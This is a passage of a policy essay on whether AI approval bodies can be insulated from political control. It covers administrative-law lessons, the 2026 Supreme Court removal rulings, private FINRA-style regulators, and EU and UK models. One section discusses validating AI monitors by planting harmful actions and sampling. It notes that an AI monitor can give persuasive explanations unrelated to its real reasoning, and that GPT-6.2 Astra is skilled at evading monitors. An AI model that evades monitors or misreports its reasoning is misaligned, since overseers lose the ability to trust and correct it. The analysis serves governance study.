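Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. Legislatures and courts have long had to oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo presents the lessons as preliminary, but several would help an approval committee:

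- **Delegate for a limited purpose.** The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be especially explicit about questions of major importance.
- **Check the process.** Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision was right can still ask whether the agency considered all the evidence. They call this "hard look" review.
- **Insist on the true reasons.** An agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it actually used, and can't invent better ones afterwards.
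- **Let the public comment.** People affected by a rule often know things that the agency doesn't, and the agency has to take their comments into account.

Caputo gives the example of setting the level of risk at which a company must carry out a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research and propose this threshold if it had clear guidance and followed a set process, but an accountable human might still need to make the final decision to accept or reject it. In another example, an AI system decides where a company's testers should look for dangers, and people approve any large change of direction.

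The approval committee could divide its work in the same way. AI systems could sort logs, design tests and suggest pass marks for the members to vote on. Only people should interpret the law that limits the committee's powers. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring even to human agencies' readings of unclear laws because, in Caputo's account, deference gave the agencies too much autonomy.

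The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. A court can check an official's explanation against the evidence the agency had at the time, but an AI monitor can generate a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. Caputo hopes that tools for reading a model's reasoning and internal workings will eventually give people more insight into AI decisions than they have into those of human agencies. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors suggests that these tools are not yet reliable enough.

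For now, the committee would have to judge an AI monitor mainly by its results. The committee could plant harmful actions in the log and count how many the monitor caught. It could also use monitors from several companies other than the applicant, and its staff could read a random sample of the actions marked safe.

Sampling finds common mistakes much more easily than rare ones. If staff checked 1,000 actions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 in a log of ten million. To bring that upper limit down to one in a million, they would have to check three million actions, which would take 100 people 150 working days.

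Some approvals would therefore rest partly on an AI system's judgment that nobody had fully checked. Whenever this happens, the committee should say so in its published reasons and give the monitor's known error rate. Legislators who allow this are delegating part of the decision to a machine, and by Tucker's test they should be able to explain that to voters too.

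## Whether the law allows an insulated AI body

A nine-year term and a fixed budget do little to insulate officials if the president can dismiss them over an unwelcome vote. The most important legal safeguard is therefore protection from dismissal, which American lawyers call for-cause protection. It lets the president remove an official for a reason such as neglect of duty, but not for disagreeing about policy.

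In two cases decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended this protection for the heads of most independent agencies but kept it for the Federal Reserve. An approval committee for AI would probably be treated like the agencies that lost the protection.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. By statute, its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the president can remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

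Precedent favoured Slaughter. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had ruled that President Roosevelt acted unlawfully in dismissing an FTC commissioner. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the commissioners were not using the president's executive power. Congress relied on that ruling for ninety years when it set up independent commissions.

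The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The Federal Trade Commission uses that power when it writes binding rules, judges alleged violations in its own proceedings and sues companies in court. An agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

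Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and be able to vote that person out. He doubted that independent agencies escape politics, since an agency free of the president tends to become more obedient to Congress.

Slaughter had proposed that courts ask only whether a limit on dismissal was reasonable, but the majority rejected this test. Even a strong economic case for insulating an AI approval committee would therefore not make the committee constitutional.

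Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that will probably lose their independence. The commission's licensing of reactors is among the closest American precedents for approving risky AI systems. Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

### Trump v. Cook

Lisa Cook's term on the Federal Reserve's board runs until 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance regulator accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies (PBS 2026). President Trump demanded on social media that she resign, and days later he sent a letter dismissing her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. The Federal Reserve Act allows removal "for cause" but does not define cause. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office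 during the lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused and four dissented. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that courts can review a president's reasons and that cause has to meet a "substantial threshold". Whether it does depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. If any past mistake were enough, a president could always find a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. A governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, none of which a post on social media had provided.

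The government had not disputed that the protection itself was constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas did in a dissent, and the majority responded by citing the history of early American banks. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. To restore trust, Roberts wrote, Congress realized that "it would have to tie its own hands". It gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, had the same structure. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even the suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit.

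This is the same commitment argument that Kydland and Prescott made almost two centuries later. In the majority's view, the Federal Reserve continues the early banks' tradition, so its governors may keep their protection.

The ruling did not decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook. No court has yet established what happened with the mortgages, and the president can restart the removal process with proper notice. Trump said he would keep trying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The majority also declined to define "cause" in full, so the next governor a president tries to remove may have to go to court to learn what it means.

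### Barrett's objection

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in the FTC case and dissented in Cook's. She found the two rulings in "serious tension". She asked how history can also support an exception if the president must control everyone who enforces the law against private parties.

The Federal Reserve does much more than set interest rates. It supervises banks, and Sotomayor pointed out that it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Barrett asked whether all these powers are close enough to monetary policy to share its protection, or whether they survive only because the Federal Reserve already has them. She also asked whether history might support other exceptions, and objected that the majority had settled such a large issue in a few paragraphs when neither side had argued it.

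Justice Elena Kagan had made a related point in 2025, when an earlier order of the Court set the Federal Reserve apart from other agencies. In a dissent quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), she wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as that of other agencies. The Court's position is less consistent than either Kagan's, which would have protected the Federal Reserve and the other agencies alike, or Thomas's, which would protect none of them.

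Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined both majorities, argued that if the Court had left the question open, people might have wondered whether the president could dismiss several governors at once, and that even temporary doubt could have caused turmoil in the world economy. This practical concern is a good reason to protect the Federal Reserve, but it gives lower courts little help in deciding who else qualifies for protection.

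### Whether an AI committee could claim the exception

The approval committee would do much of what the FTC does. It would enforce the law against private parties by setting conditions for AI companies, refusing their applications and withdrawing permissions from those that broke the rules.

An AI body would therefore need its own exception. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices might look for founding-era counterparts that justify independence. AI has no such counterpart, since Congress first regulated a dangerous new machine in 1838, when it required inspections of steamboat boilers after the founding generation was gone.

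The committee's lawyers could instead argue from principle. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve need not be "trapped in amber", meaning that it can differ from the early banks if it follows the same principle. The lawyers might say the principle is to keep a power from politicians when nobody would otherwise trust their promises. That could cover AI safety testing if AI companies expect the government to give in on it. But Roberts described the principle much more narrowly, as keeping politics out of monetary policy, and a majority that had just ended the FTC's independence would have little reason to broaden it.

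Congress could try to make the committee part of the Federal Reserve. The Court seems to anticipate such attempts in a footnote to the ruling, where it says it is not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether an AI agent may run a hospital's drug orders is far removed from monetary policy. The attempt could also invite new lawsuits that put the Federal Reserve's existing protection at risk.

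A third possibility is to make the committee resemble a court. The justices left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist bodies such as the Tax Court, which decides disputes between taxpayers and the government. An AI tribunal could similarly hear disputes between a company and a government safety agency. However, the ruling counted the FTC's in-house judging as executive power, and granting permission for future conduct looks more like licensing than settling a dispute over past taxes.

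### What Congress could still do

A committee that only investigated and reported would be much easier to defend legally. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term.

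An insulated AI body of this kind could test agents, estimate their risks and publish a recommendation, while an official whom the president can dismiss would make the decision. The law could require that official to explain publicly any departure from the recommendation. A president could still approve a dangerous agent, but would have to contradict nine experts in writing. Britain set interest rates in much the same way between 1994 and 1997.

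Congress can also make a committee harder for the president to control even if the president can dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several methods, including requirements for Senate confirmation, a quorum, and supermajority votes.

A law could require at least seven of the approval committee's nine members to take part in any approval, and allow only the Senate to confirm new members. If a president then dismissed three cautious members, the remaining six could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Dismissing members would therefore be a poor way to get an agent approved quickly, but a president could easily use it to stop all approvals, for instance to punish an AI company.

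Requiring members from both parties would help less than it once did. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that many commissions designed to include both parties now operate with one or two commissioners, all from one party.

The legal protection of the committee's staff is also uncertain. Examiners need protection from companies that complain about them to politicians, but the FTC ruling did not settle whether the president can dismiss officials below an agency's leadership. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, writes that the ruling "opens the door" to arguments that the president can.

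### A private regulator

The most popular way around the ruling in 2026 was to have a private body make the decisions. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization. It is a private nonprofit that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

Thomas proposed a version for AI in April, and Google published one in June. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for a similar American standards body on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, and the new regulator would report to the SEC.

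Thomas's design is the most detailed. Every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join the organization. Models, including those a company kept for its own staff, would need to pass safety evaluations before use. A company could appeal a finding to the organization's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

The organization's independence would come from its board. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas argues that the president could not dismiss them because they would not be government officials. The president would still control the head of the supervising agency, and so would have several ways to influence the organization.

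| | Thomas's design | What a president's appointee could do |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Member companies elect some governors; independent governors hold a majority | Veto new independent governors |
| Rules | The organization drafts them | Reject them, or write a rule if the organization fails to |
| Money | A charge on companies that supply computing power | Refuse to approve the budget, within limits set by law |
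| Enforcement | The organization's staff examine companies | Hear appeals and act against companies directly |

A president who disliked strict rules could therefore have the agency reject each one. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons for its own rulemaking and let courts review disputes, which would slow the president down. The board would still be better protected against dismissal than against obstruction.

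The charge on computing power is clever because cloud companies would pass it on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten to stop paying. It would also cover salaries of about $1 million for engineers, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

Thomas would base the supervisor on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing group, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with cyber or biological attacks. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes industry. Thomas responds that any supervisor, wherever it is placed in government, will now follow the party in power.

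### Too private or too public

The president's appointee has so much influence in this design because of the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this constitutional rule, Congress cannot give government power to a private body unless a government agency stays in charge of how the body uses it.

In 2020, for example, Congress created a private authority to set safety and drug rules for horse racing under FTC oversight. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the law was unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and a different appeals court then upheld the amended law.

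The doctrine can also limit enforcement. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can put a broker out of business, so it is a use of public power. Ordering an AI company to withdraw an agent from every customer could do similar damage, so a court might require a government review first. That would be a serious weakness if the agent was dangerous and the review took a month.

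The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a private regulator under loose government control uses public power without enough accountability, but that tight control brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Thomas's article does not discuss another risk of tight control. If officials chose an AI board's members, a court could treat the board as part of the government and strike down the members' protection from dismissal. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board to oversee auditors. Congress designated it a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appointed its members. When a challenge to the board reached the Supreme Court in 2010, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down its members' protection from dismissal.

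Thomas's board mostly chooses its own members, which helps limit the government's role in appointments, but it cannot choose its first members. Thomas suggests that the statute could name them or that a committee including the supervising agency could select them. Either method gives the government some control over appointments. The board must be public enough to satisfy one doctrine and private enough to fall outside the other, and whether it meets both conditions will remain unsettled until someone challenges it in court.

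### Further from voters, closer to industry

Suppose an AI regulator on this model approves an agent that later causes a disaster. The president could say that a private board had approved it, the board could say that the supervising agency had accepted its rules, and the agency could say that the board had the experts. Roberts's worry about knowing whom to blame applies more strongly here than it did to the FTC, since presidents at least appointed the FTC's members.

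The board would also be close to the companies. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so the industry governors need only two others to win a vote. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so any five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would also keep out anyone the industry feared. An insulated government committee risks capture too, but the companies it regulates would not vote on its members.

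A government could reduce the problem by dropping the industry's say over independent governors. It could also reserve the largest decisions for a government official. Congress would set the acceptable level of risk, the private organization would run tests and inspect companies, and the official would sign any approval that exposed the public to serious danger. This arrangement fits the view in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele 2026), a Roosevelt Institute article, that such organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

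Supporters emphasize what the government can't easily do by itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* argues that member fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without annual votes in Congress, while the government would keep the final say on binding rules. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same money, speed and freedom to hire, but says it never has.

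The proposals also leave a gap in the oversight of AI autonomy because they mainly cover the companies that develop frontier models, not the hospitals and banks that decide how closely to check an AI agent's work.

### The plans in late 2026

The Trump administration was divided about whether it wanted a regulator. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). By July Bessent's plan was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

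Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September created no regulator.

An executive order could only have started the process. Thomas thinks a president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary version of the body, and could refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored its standards. Compulsory membership and binding rules would need an act of Congress. A president who had just gained the power to dismiss regulators would then have to sign a law giving up some influence over a new one.

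### The European Union

In the European Union, the obstacle is a limit on how much discretion legislators can give an agency. The limit comes from a 1958 case brought by Meroni, an Italian steel company. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steel firms to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni challenged its bill and won. Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined tasks that it can supervise, but not wide discretion over policy.

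The European Central Bank avoids this problem because the treaties directly grant its powers and independence. Giving an AI committee the same standing would require a treaty change, which every member state would have to accept.

EU courts have since allowed agencies somewhat more room. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. Britain had argued that this gave the regulator too much discretion, but the court found that the law limited the power with detailed conditions. An EU agency might therefore be able to approve welfare agents if the law set a specific standard, such as wrongly refusing no more than 2% of valid claims, but probably not if the law let it approve whatever it considered safe enough. The doctrine pushes legislators to make the value choices themselves, as Tucker recommends.

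The EU's AI Office, set up in 2024, is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and not an independent agency. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand changes, order a model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office does this work for the Commission, which holds the powers and also promotes Europe's AI industry.

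That partly insulates the office from national governments, since the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. But the office is not insulated from the commissioners, who could overrule its experts to settle a trade dispute with the United States.

Drug approval is a better European model for AI approvals. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug and publish their opinion. The Commission then makes the formal decision and nearly always follows that opinion. The Commission keeps the legal power, as Meroni requires, but rejecting the scientists' advice would attract attention.

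### The United Kingdom

Britain has neither problem, because courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament can create an approval committee by ordinary law, give it wide discretion and protect its members as strongly as it likes.

The law strongly protects the three people who lead the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts. The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss any of them. An AI law could copy this rule, so that a minister would have to persuade MPs from several parties before removing a member of the AI body.

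The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has no such protection. It is part of a government department, and ministers could close it without a vote. Separate legal status alone would not protect it. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth pushed out the chair of the competition authority, which had recently gained new powers over large technology companies. They appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair.

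Parliament can also undo any law it has passed. In 2011 it passed a law to stop prime ministers from choosing election dates to suit themselves. Under that law, an early election normally needed the votes of two-thirds of MPs. When the government could not get two-thirds in 2019, Parliament passed a short law by simple majority to hold the election anyway. It repealed the 2011 law in 2022.

A British government with a majority could easily pass a law abolishing an AI approval committee or ending the Bank of England's independence. The Bank's independence has lasted since the 1990s because ending it would alarm investors and raise the government's borrowing costs within hours. An AI committee would have little of that protection, because few investors would sell government bonds if ministers abolished it. The committee would be most vulnerable in its first years, before it had a track record.
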